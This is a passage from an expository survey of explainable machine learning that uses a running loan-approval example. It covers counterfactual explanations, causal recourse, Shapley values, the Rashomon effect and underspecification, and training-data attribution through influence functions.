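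No current method does best on all these requirements. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. Wachter's method was among those that found the closest counterfactuals, but these could fall where the data contain few real cases. DiCE, a method built for diversity, was among those that changed the fewest variables, but its counterfactuals were less realistic than those of methods that model the data's distribution. The requirements also conflict. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and reported that requiring plausibility often reduces diversity when variables are strongly related, because few different combinations are then realistic.

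Some methods keep their counterfactuals realistic by searching through a second model that has learned what typical inputs look like. The explanation then depends partly on how good the second model is, which is a problem because it is supposed to be about the first. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes how the original model is trained so that its counterfactuals become more plausible and actionable. This may well work better for future applicants, but it cannot explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

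### Acting on an explanation

Barocas and colleagues identify further assumptions that matter once somebody acts on the advice. One is that a change in a variable corresponds to something a person can do. People can raise their income by changing jobs or waiting for a raise, and either choice also affects how long they have been in their job. Another is that the loan is the only thing that matters to them. Somebody who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in their current one to improve a credit score.

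The advice also assumes moving in the recommended direction always helps. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots could be refused again. And it assumes there are only two outcomes, whereas lenders also set interest rates. A lender that explains how to qualify for a loan has to choose which interest rate the explanation applies to, and Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose the rate that earns it the most.

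Offering several explanations gives the applicant more choice but reveals more of the model. An applicant who knows that model A is linear can work out the whole rule by drawing a line through two explanations, an income of 40 with savings of 20 and an income of 30 with savings of 40.

After a lender retrains its model, even applicants who followed the advice exactly can still be refused. The closest approved input lies at the edge of approval, so if the lender raised the threshold from 100 to 102, an applicant who had reached an income of 40 would be refused again. This matters for recourse, meaning action a person can take to get a different decision. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model changes.

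Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often such advice fails. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for each network. They made 200 changed versions of every network, for example by retraining it on resampled data, starting from different random weights, adding or deleting data, or slightly altering its parameters. Retraining on resampled data changed only 4.9% of the networks' ordinary predictions. Yet on average only 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method remained valid, depending on the dataset. The table gives results for HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records.

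| Method | How it allows for a changed model | Counterfactuals still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | It doesn't | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the parameters | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests a sample of retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, strict setting | Moves towards a real case in a stable region | 100% | 1.37 |

The most robust methods generally require larger changes from people. APΔS did better than Wachter's method on both measures here, so the trade-off is not strict. But its success depended heavily on the data and on how the model changed. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the parameters, but only 11% remained valid after retraining from new random weights. A claim that an explanation is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of change to the model.

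Other recent methods let the developer choose how cautious to be. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one that samples many plausible versions of a model. The developer uses one setting to choose the minimum average probability of the desired outcome across those versions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have also computed regions of counterfactuals that tolerate small perturbations. For our applicant, a region might be "any income from 42 upwards", which is close to a general rule.

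### What a counterfactual establishes about causes

Suppose the lender is right that model A would have approved the application with an income of 40. One philosophical defence of counterfactual explanations uses Woodward's definition to argue that the lender's statement also identifies a cause. Setting income to 40 while keeping savings at 20 changes the decision, so income is a cause of the model refusing the application rather than approving it. The claim is only about the model, so it does not matter whether the applicant could earn 40.

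Many counterfactuals change several variables together. Another lender might approve only people whose income and savings are each at least 40. The applicant fails both tests, so her refusal is overdetermined, and changing either variable alone makes no difference. The defence treats income and savings as a single combined variable. Intervening on the pair reverses the decision, so the pair is a cause and each member is part of a cause. Since researchers can combine any group of inputs in this way, every true counterfactual gives some causal information about the model. This kind of guarantee is called causal certification.

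The definition of a cause needs an extra condition, that no smaller part of the reported change would have been enough to reverse the decision. Suppose the application form also asks for shoe size, which model A ignores, and a method reports that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of 40 and larger shoes. Changing both does reverse the decision, so without the extra condition shoe size would count as part of a cause. The closest counterfactual under Wachter's distance always meets the condition, because an unnecessary change would add to the distance. A counterfactual chosen for plausibility may fail it, as the one with an income of 40 and savings of 30 did.

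The method does not guarantee that an explanation includes every cause of the decision. Savings are as much a cause of model A's refusal as income is, since raising them to 40 would also have reversed it, but the method reports only income because that change has the smaller distance, 1 rather than 4. Such omissions matter most to people who want to contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The white law student's explanations in the table never mention race, although the same network predicted better grades for black students when it treated them as white. A dishonest lender could even hide the role of race by defining distance so that any change of race counted as enormous.

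The proposed supplement would give people two lists. The first, perhaps a searchable database, would contain every input that is a cause by itself and every group of inputs that is a cause only in combination. The second would contain a few counterfactuals chosen for their practical use. For model A the first list is short, because income and savings are each causes by themselves. But a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion groups to test, each at many possible values, and nobody has shown that testing them all is feasible for large models. An auditor could more realistically check a few inputs that the law forbids lenders to use, such as race, alone and in small combinations.

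### Whether one case explains anything

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, also rely on Woodward but reach a less favourable conclusion. Woodward sets stricter requirements for an explanation than for a cause. An explanation must include an equation that relates the causes to the outcome and is at least approximately true, and the counterfactual cases should follow from that equation.

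In an example from White and d'Avila Garcez, a bank's model refuses Mr Jones a loan on an income of $32,000 but would have approved it on $35,000. The model might ignore every increase until income reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The single case fits both possibilities and doesn't show how much each input matters or how the inputs interact. White and d'Avila Garcez add that no physicist would accept a list of such cases in place of the governing equation.

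Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sets out Woodward's definition of an explanation. An explanation consists of a generalisation relating changes in X to changes in Y, together with the actual value of X. The generalisation must give the correct value of Y for the actual value of X and for at least one other value of X that leads to a different Y. One correct counterfactual case is therefore enough if it comes with a generalisation. Buijsman objects that the usual tools supply the case without the generalisation. On this account, good explanations let people work out what would happen in a wide range of other cases.

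The loan example shows why the missing part matters. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 40 and spends 5 of her savings on moving. Model A now gives her a score of 2 × 40 + 15 = 95 and rejects her application again. The original explanation was true and named a genuine cause, but it did not mention savings, so it gave her no reason to protect them. Anyone who knows the equation can work out that she now needs an income of 42.5.

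This supports White and d'Avila Garcez when the aim is to understand how the model treats people like the applicant. But their title is too strong if she asks only whether a higher income alone would have been enough, because the counterfactual fully answers that question.

For a network, there may be no equation that is both exact and short. White and d'Avila Garcez recommend their own method, CLEAR, which creates artificial cases around the real one, runs them through the model and fits a simpler equation to the results. It then compares the equation's predictions with real counterfactuals. In one example, a network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 0.57, whereas the fitted equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR helpfully reports this error of 0.04, but near a threshold an error of that size could make a refusal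 look like an approval. A single counterfactual covers far less than an equation, but anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once.

White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a data scientist and a bank customer need different amounts of detail. A generalisation much shorter than the full equation can meet Buijsman's requirement. For example, "With savings of 20, the model approves any income of 40 or more" covers both the applicant's actual case and the counterfactual one. She can also learn from it that the income threshold depends on her savings. A lender with a more complicated model could test such a sentence by holding her other inputs fixed and running the model at several incomes below and above 40.

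## Causes of the output and causes in the world

Running model A on different inputs shows what would change its decision, but not whether a higher income would make the applicant save more or repay more reliably.

### Inputs that cause only the output

An input variable can cause a model's output without causing the outcome the model predicts, just as a barometer reading causes a forecast but not the storm.

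A model's input may be an effect of the outcome it predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infection partly from symptoms. Infection causes coughing, and coughing raises the predicted risk. Cough drops lower an infected visitor's predicted risk but don't cure the infection.

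The input and the outcome may also share a cause, which statisticians call confounding. People who are careful with money may both save more and repay more reliably. Savings would then predict repayment even if they had no effect on it.

An input can also be a proxy for a variable the model does not have. A lender may leave race out of its model and still treat people differently by race, because one of the inputs correlates with race. A counterfactual explanation would mention only the proxy.

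The best-known case is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted the risk of death for patients who came to hospital with pneumonia. It rated those with asthma as lower risk than those without, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where they received more treatment. Buijsman retells the case in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*.

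Asthma was a cause of the model's output, since adding it to a patient's record lowered the predicted risk. But a hospital that used these predictions to decide who could go home would send home asthma patients, whose risk was low only because the hospital used to keep them. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, but he defines a confounder as influencing both of the other variables, and care does not cause asthma. Instead, asthma affected the care patients received, which affected their survival. Asthma may therefore have lowered the death rate while the hospital's routine lasted, and still be dangerous for anyone who gets ordinary care. The model had no variable for care, so it could not separate these two effects.

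With images, it can be hard to tell even what causes the output. A network that examines chest X-rays receives pixels, but a doctor may want to know whether it responded to fluid around the lung. Nobody can change the fluid in an X-ray as easily as the income on a form. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) therefore uses images that experts have labelled. An algorithm tests which labels remain statistically related to the prediction after accounting for other labels. Depending on the pattern, it concludes that a label causes the prediction, that the two only share an unmeasured cause, or that the data leave both possibilities open. These conclusions require large samples and the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link, so they are weaker evidence than a direct intervention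 would give.

### Recourse as an intervention in the world

By Wachter's method, an income of 40 would have been enough for the applicant if her savings stayed at 20. But people often save more when they earn more. Suppose that in her case savings = 0.5 × income + 5. If her income rises from 30 to 38, her savings rise to 24 and her score is 2 × 38 + 24 = 100, so she needs to earn only 8 more, not 10.

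Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build a method on this point. They look for the cheapest action after which the model would approve the person, counting everything the action brings about. This requires a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances as well as access to the lender's model. The calculation has three steps:

- Abduction works out what is particular to this person. If savings = 0.5 × income + u for everyone, her u is 20 − 15 = 5.
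- Action replaces the usual causes of income with the constant 38.
- Prediction runs the remaining equations with her own u, which gives savings of 24 and a score of 100.

In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a man earning $75,000 with $25,000 in the bank can get a loan by raising his balance to $30,000. If he saves 30% of his salary, a raise to $85,000 would also be enough, and by their measure it would take about half as much effort. They also compared actions based on ordinary counterfactuals with actions chosen using causal equations, for 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks. The equations were estimated from real German credit data. The actions based on ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort with one type of classifier and 65% more with another.

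Side effects can also work against people. Rice farmers may learn from a counterfactual that a higher field would improve their yield, but moving uphill also lowers the temperature, which may cancel the gain. In general, acting directly on a counterfactual is sure to work only if the variables a person changes do not affect the model's other inputs, or if the person holds those inputs fixed.

The method also requires specifying what kind of action a person will take. If the applicant's income rises to 34, her savings reach 22 and her score is 90. A gift of 10 from her family then brings her score to the 100 she needs, provided she keeps saving as before. This is an additive intervention, because it preserves the link between income and savings. Pearl's do(savings = 32) would cut that link. Some variables, such as a credit score, cannot be set directly but change when their causes do.

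### When the causal model is wrong

Suppose the applicant actually saves only a quarter of any extra income. At an income of 38, her savings are 22 and her score is 98, so model A rejects her again. Wachter's cruder advice would have worked, since an income of 40 would have given her a score of 102.5. Using a causal model reduces the effort required partly by removing a safety margin, which is not worthwhile if the causal model is wrong.

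Such mistakes are hard to rule out. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects further variables, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations, however much data they have. Even randomised experiments may not help. For example, half of all people might save a lot on an income of 30, and half might save a lot on 38. The heavy savers might be the same people at both incomes, or each person might save a lot at only one of them. An experiment that assigns incomes at random gives the same result either way, because each person is observed at only one income. The applicant's question is counterfactual, one rung above what the experiment can establish.

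Karimi and colleagues therefore recommend planning for uncertainty. They simulated loan applicants with seven variables, including education, income and savings. They gave every method the correct causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, but the methods made different assumptions about the equations relating the variables. The table shows how often each method's advice worked when the lender used each of three kinds of model.

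| Equations behind the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Average cost, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Linear, fitted to data | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Flexible curves, fitted to data | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| An average over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| None, only average effects on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

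The 19% is the worst result, and the same linear equations did much better with the other two models. Still, a small error in predicting the side effects can leave a person just short of the threshold. Allowing for uncertainty mostly solved this, but required moderately larger changes from the person. In practice, the graph may also be wrong or there may be a hidden common cause, and the simulation tested neither possibility.

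### Approval without improvement

A correct prediction that the model will approve an applicant is little evidence of whether she will repay. An applicant with savings of 20 could borrow another 20 from her brother for a week, show savings of 40 and get the loan. If savings predict repayment only because careful people save, the borrowed money does not make her more likely to repay.

König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome it predicts. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

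P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, x is what the lender knows about the person, and γ is the confidence required. Only actions on causes of Y can qualify. They tested it on simulated data, including a case in which an employer predicts programming skill from such things as a degree and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Wachter's method and causal recourse both advised applicants only to polish their GitHub profiles. In each of the three simulations where an effect was available as a shortcut, almost nobody who followed these two methods improved. The new method advised getting a degree or experience. This led to real improvement but took more effort.

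Some applicants may reasonably prefer the shortcut, but it can stop working once enough people use it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulated applicants following the advice and the company then retraining its model on data that include them. In a simulation based on college grades, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed either of the older methods, but did not fall for people who had acted on causes. The researchers had set the costs so that the older methods would choose effects, which means a drop this large is possible but not necessarily typical.

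Acting on a cause is not always safe either. In one constructed example, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The model rejects only people with no degree and no GitHub activity, all of whom are unqualified. If they all earn degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified, because most lack an unrecorded trait that also matters. Once these new degree holders make up a fifth of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

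A recommendation to get vaccinated can hide the real reason for a high predicted Covid risk, such as a person's country of origin. Advice that leaves out race because nobody can change it can have the same problem. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup therefore suggest also giving people explanations they can use to contest the decision.

### Dividing the credit between correlated inputs

Many tools explain an output by giving each input variable a number for its contribution. The most popular are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute them, a program starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time. It records how much each input changes the expected output, then averages these changes over every possible order.

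The hard part is deciding what to assume about the inputs not yet revealed. The observational version uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among people who share the revealed values x_S, which keeps the correlations in the data. The interventional version uses E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] and draws the remaining inputs from the whole population, which breaks their correlations with the revealed ones. Here "do" sets entries on the form without changing anything in the applicant's life.

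Suppose past customers had an average income of 40 and average savings of 25, and that savings always equaled 0.5 × income + 5. Their average score was 105, so the Shapley values divide the applicant's 25-point shortfall between income and savings. The interventional version gives income 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 and savings 20 − 25 = −5. In the observational version, either input can be calculated from the other, so whichever comes first gets all −25 and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each input −12.5.

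A model B that ignores savings and computes 2.5 × income + 5 would give every past customer the same score as model A.

| How the program treats inputs not yet revealed | Model A: income | Model A: savings | Model B: income | Model B: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the correlation | −20 | −5 | −25 | 0 |
| Keeps the correlation | −12.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Follows the causal link from income to savings | −22.5 | −2.5 | −25 | 0 |

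The observational version does not distinguish the two models, even though raising savings alone to 40 would get the applicant a loan from model A and not from model B. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. A model that predicted death did not use body mass index, but body mass index still received credit for the predictions because it correlated with variables that the model did use.

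Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat attribution as a causal problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they favour the interventional version for almost all uses. It also reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view, because breaking the correlations means running the model on cases that never occur, such as an income of 30 with savings of 25 in the loan example. Model A's formula gives a sensible output for that case, but a network could give any output so far from its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated inputs in which many of the test points fall well outside the data.

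Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and for a loan they want attributions "true to the model". They ranked each applicant's inputs by both versions and set the top-ranked inputs to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed with a logistic regression, because an input's interventional value is the change in log odds from setting that input to its average.

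For biology they prefer attributions "true to the data". In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the 40. It shared credit among correlated genes, so true causes that the model had not used could still appear in the ranking. This is useful for choosing which genes to test next, but it does not separate causes from genes that are merely correlated with them. The last row of the table does make such a distinction, because it uses the causal link from income to savings, which must be known beforehand.

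### Can a predictive model explain the world?

Scientists who use machine learning often care about the phenomenon rather than the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2019 that an opaque model can help them understand a phenomenon if link uncertainty is low, meaning that good scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. On this view, the problem with many models is a lack of such evidence rather than their opacity. Räz and Beisbart criticised the argument at length in 2022. Buijsman sides with them and argues that low link uncertainty does not by itself produce a new causal explanation.

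His main example is PkANN, a model that predicts how matter is distributed across the universe. Its developers trained it on physics simulations, and its predictions differ from theirs by less than 1%, so the link is about as good as one could ask for. But PkANN alone provides accurate values without a mechanism or general causal rule. The explanation comes from the physics in the simulations, and PkANN reduces the computation needed. This seems right about PkANN, but it does not show that a model can never point scientists to a cause they had overlooked.

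Buijsman is more hopeful about models that researchers build for causal questions. Some of these learn a causal graph from data, though not reliably. One method found a certain true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35, and it drew one false arrow in 95. Others take the graph as given and estimate the strength of an effect. In double machine learning, researchers write

y = θT + g(X) + E₁ and T = m(X) + E₂

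where T is the supposed cause, y the outcome, X the variables that may affect both, and E₁ and E₂ are errors. One model predicts T from X and another predicts y from X. The researchers subtract the predictions and see how what is left of y varies with what is left of T. The slope is θ, the effect of T. An ordinary predictive model has only the first equation, and so neglects the influence of X on T. Researchers used the method to study oil spills and found that chemical dispersants slowed the breakdown of oil in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. The estimate is only as good as the graph, and a common cause missing from X would still distort it.

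Another approach is to extract a small set of causal equations from an existing predictive network. Buijsman regards these equations as candidates for scientists to test. Equations extracted from the pneumonia model would accurately describe how asthma lowers the predicted risk, but they would be as misleading as the model if taken as medical claims. Buijsman expects a similar problem with climate networks that violate the conservation of energy.

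If predictive models mislead because they use correlations, developers could try to make them rely on causes from the start. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue that this would "soften or resolve" the conflict between performance and explainability, along with conflicts over fairness, privacy and robustness. They say accurate models become hard to explain when they exploit obscure correlations that change unpredictably under interventions.

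Their evidence is one simulation of 6,000 hospital patients, in which models predict who will be readmitted. A model that used only a laboratory measurement and the hospital, which the true causal graph marks as legitimate causes, did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with less causal knowledge, trained on data from more hospitals, did better on patients from an unfamiliar hospital. The researchers measured explainability as the share of variation in the output that comes from legitimate causes, so a model with no other inputs scores 100% by construction, as their appendix acknowledges. The causal model also received the hospital as an input, while the others had only noisy information about it, which may account for some of its lead in accuracy.

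The simulation used a single graph with one set of coefficients, and the researchers knew both because they wrote them. Its baseline was a logistic regression with four inputs, which is already easy to explain. The simulation did not test whether causal training could make a large network easier to explain without reducing its accuracy. Even a network that used only true causes could combine them in a way nobody can follow.

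## What training data explain and what they leave open

A lender can know exactly how its model works but not why it has that model rather than another that fits the same records. Models that fit those records equally well may base their decisions on different factors.

### Three models for one set of records

Suppose again that savings equalled 0.5 × income + 5 for every past applicant. Model A still requires 2 × income + savings to be at least 100, and model B, which ignores savings, approves any income of at least 38. A new model C ignores income and approves any savings of at least 24. In the records an income of 38 always came with savings of 24, and 2 × 38 + 24 = 100, so the three models make the same decision about every past applicant. All three also refuse the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20.

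| Model | Closest approved input | If only income rises to 40 | If only savings rise to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income 40, savings 20 | Approves | Approves |
| B | Income 38, savings 20 | Approves | Refuses |
| C | Income 30, savings 24 | Refuses | Approves |

Each of these counterfactual explanations is true of its own model. If a lender using model C tells an applicant to save 4 more, following that advice would not help her at a lender using model B.

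There are infinitely many such models. Any rule of the form

a × income + b × savings ≥ 38a + 24b

agrees with these three on all the records, provided a and b are not negative and not both zero. Model A has a = 2 and b = 1. A million more customers with the same link between income and savings would not narrow the choice. A few customers with an income of 30 and savings of 40 might, because models A and C approve them and model B refuses them, and the lender could see whether they repay.

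The training data underdetermine the model, which is a separate problem from researchers disagreeing about how to explain one fixed network. Machine learning researchers call this underdetermination the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term in 2001 and pointed out that equally good models gave different importance to the same inputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen relative tolerance of the best loss observed. If the best model has a loss of 0.200 and the tolerance is 5%, the set includes every model with a loss of up to 0.210.

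Models in the set can also differ in the decision itself. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases where one model denies somebody a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it. The lender can explain how its model reached the refusal but cannot use the model's accuracy to justify it.

### How much equally good models differ

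The loan records are artificially tidy, since real savings never follow income exactly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether the same thing happens with real data and large networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained the same kind of model many times, changing only something that should not matter, and compared the trained models on harder tests.

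D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example is the closest to the loan example. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers predicting a trait usually group them and keep one variant from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank on the British test barely predicted its rank on the other test (a rank correlation of 0.135).

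In the image experiments, they changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one, repeating only the last stage of training for BiT. They tested the copies on ImageNet, the usual test, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

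| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Two copies disagree on an ImageNet picture | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Correct on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two copies disagree on an ObjectNet picture | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet arises because both copies are often wrong, and there are many ways to be wrong. Heavily pixelated pictures give clearer evidence that the copies differ. The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy on these pictures had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, against 0.1 on ordinary pictures, so some copies were better at the pixelated ones than others.

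D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, starting from five separately trained copies of the language model BERT. All the models agreed well with human judges, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they associated professions with women or men, and the correlation between these associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Two auditors who examined different models could reasonably give very different reports of how much the models leaned on gender stereotypes.

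None of these experiments compared explanations directly, but two networks that treat new inputs differently support different counterfactuals.

In a simple epidemic model, early case counts determine how fast cases grow but not how high they peak. Suppose an infection spreads at rate β and each patient stays infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Cases grow by about 10% a day whether β = 0.3 and D = 5 or β = 0.15 and D = 20, but at the peak about 6% of the population is ill with the first pair of values and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting guess for D determined which values their program returned. An explanation of why the model forecasts a 30% peak therefore includes that starting guess, which a programmer picked for convenience.

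The pneumonia model failed for a different reason. Its training records made asthma look protective, so retraining on them would most likely reproduce the mistake. If underspecification causes a mistake, retraining on the same data may remove it or replace it with another.

*ElliCE* (2026) describes a method that looks for counterfactuals that stay valid for every model in an approximate Rashomon set. In the loan example, an income of 38 with savings of 24 would satisfy models A, B and C, and every other rule of the same form. That is safe advice for an applicant who expects the lender to retrain, but it is a poor explanation of a refusal by model B, because it includes a change in savings, which model B does not use.

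*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues for the opposite emphasis, that models which make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms should have different explanations. Some established measures of explanation quality fail this test because they favour the same explanation for all the models. The two positions are compatible because they concern different things to be explained. Advice that covers all the models describes what the records support, but an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know about the model that made it.

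### Choosing a simple model from the set

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees the Rashomon effect as an opportunity. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she argues that a large set of good models will often include simple ones, so a lender can pick a model that needs no separate explanation. Her main reason is that very noisy data cannot support a very complicated rule. When chance strongly affects who repays, simple and complex models become statistically hard to tell apart. She and her collaborators have proved versions of this under fairly general conditions.

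Rudin's experience with New York's power grid suggests a further advantage of simple models. A complex model trained on records going back to the 1880s recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data, and the simple models ended up more accurate than the complex ones.

This reply is strong where it applies. Nobody should accept an approximate explanation of a complicated credit model if a short rule predicts repayment equally well. Rudin limits the claim to problems such as loans, criminal risk and much of healthcare. Her argument from noise gives little reason to expect a short rule for writing text or for recognising objects in photographs, where the right answer is usually clear from the picture.

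Simplicity also does not narrow the choice to one model. Model B uses only income and model C only savings, each with one threshold, so they are equally simple, but they give the applicant opposite advice. Rudin suggests checking which inputs matter in all good models, which in none, and which only in some. Income and savings each matter only in some. The lender would learn that its records cannot separate the two inputs, but it would still have to choose a model on other grounds, such as fairness. A simple model adopted today also does not explain a refusal based on a different model last year.

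### Leaving out one training example

If the records do not single out one model, the history of training may still explain why the lender ended up with the one it has. The usual approach is to ask what would have happened if a particular example had been missing. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) writes this leave-one-out effect as

Δ_i = V(x; θ without example i) − V(x; θ)

where x is the input in question, V is some number that describes the output, such as the probability of refusal, and θ stands for the parameters that training produces. This is an intervention on the training set. Computing it exactly for every example takes too many training runs to be feasible, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes.

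Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. Instead of removing an example, one imagines giving it a tiny extra weight ε. The best parameters for the reweighted data are those at which the slope of the total loss is zero:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(z_j, θ) + ε ∇L(z_i, θ) = 0

N is the number of examples, L(z_j, θ) is the loss on example j, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

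dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient for example i, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Leaving the example out removes its weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N. Multiplying by g_V, the gradient of V with respect to the parameters, gives the estimate

Δ_i ≈ (1/N) g_V · H⁻¹ g_i

For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same income for everyone, and training minimises half the squared error on incomes of 20, 30 and 70. The best prediction is their average, 40. For the person who earns 70, the gradient is 40 − 70 = −30, and both H and g_V are 1, so the formula predicts a change of −30/3 = −10 if that person is left out. The average actually falls to 25, a change of −15. The error is large because leaving out one person in three is not a small change to the training data. With 1,000 people,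 the estimate would be within 0.1% of the true change.

With neural networks, developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a network has many minima, so retraining may arrive at a different one. The Hessian may also have no inverse, as in the loan example. The scores 2 × income + savings, 2.5 × income + 5 and 5 × savings − 20 are equal for every past customer, so moving from model A to model B or C doesn't change the loss. The loss has zero curvature in that direction, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by zero. Programmers commonly add a small constant to the Hessian to avoid this, but then the estimate depends partly on the constant.

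### Testing the estimates against retraining

Researchers check such estimates with the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. An attribution method gives each training example a score for its effect on one output. To test the method, they draw many random subsets of the training data and add up the scores in each subset to predict the output of a model trained only on that subset. They then train those models and measure the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0 for guessing.

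The score is a causal test because it involves changing the training data and retraining the model. But it measures only how well a method ranks subsets of the data by their effect on the output, so a method could rank every subset correctly and still be badly wrong about how much the output would change. It also tests sums over large groups of examples, so a good result only indirectly supports the claim that a particular record caused a particular refusal.

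For language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a second kind of test, in which a method has to find the documents known to support a fact the model has stated. This test takes much less computation, but a document can state a fact without having affected the model, which might have learned it from many other documents. The paper also finds that redundant and distracting documents lower the methods' performance. To address this, it scores each document by its most relevant tokens rather than by an average over all of them.

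*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reverses the calculation. The method takes a text the model has written, trains one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely, and measures how the loss on each training example changes. The reversal is valid for very small steps of plain gradient descent, because training on an example then changes the loss on the text exactly as much as training on the text changes the loss on the example. This saves a lot of computation, but the method shares a weakness with influence functions, which is that it intervenes on the finished model and never on the training data. Checking it by repeatedly retraining a large model is impractical, so evidence that it would predict the results of retraining has to come from much smaller models.

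### Copies, seeds and small contributions

Even exact retraining would not always give a useful answer. Suppose two web pages state the same obscure fact, and either is enough for a model to learn it. Leaving out either page alone changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, although the model would not know the fact if both were left out. This is overdetermination, as in the example of the lamp with two switches. Methods that add up separate scores can make the opposite mistake. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), they tend to count near-duplicates several times, so a list of the ten most influential documents may contain ten copies of the same document.

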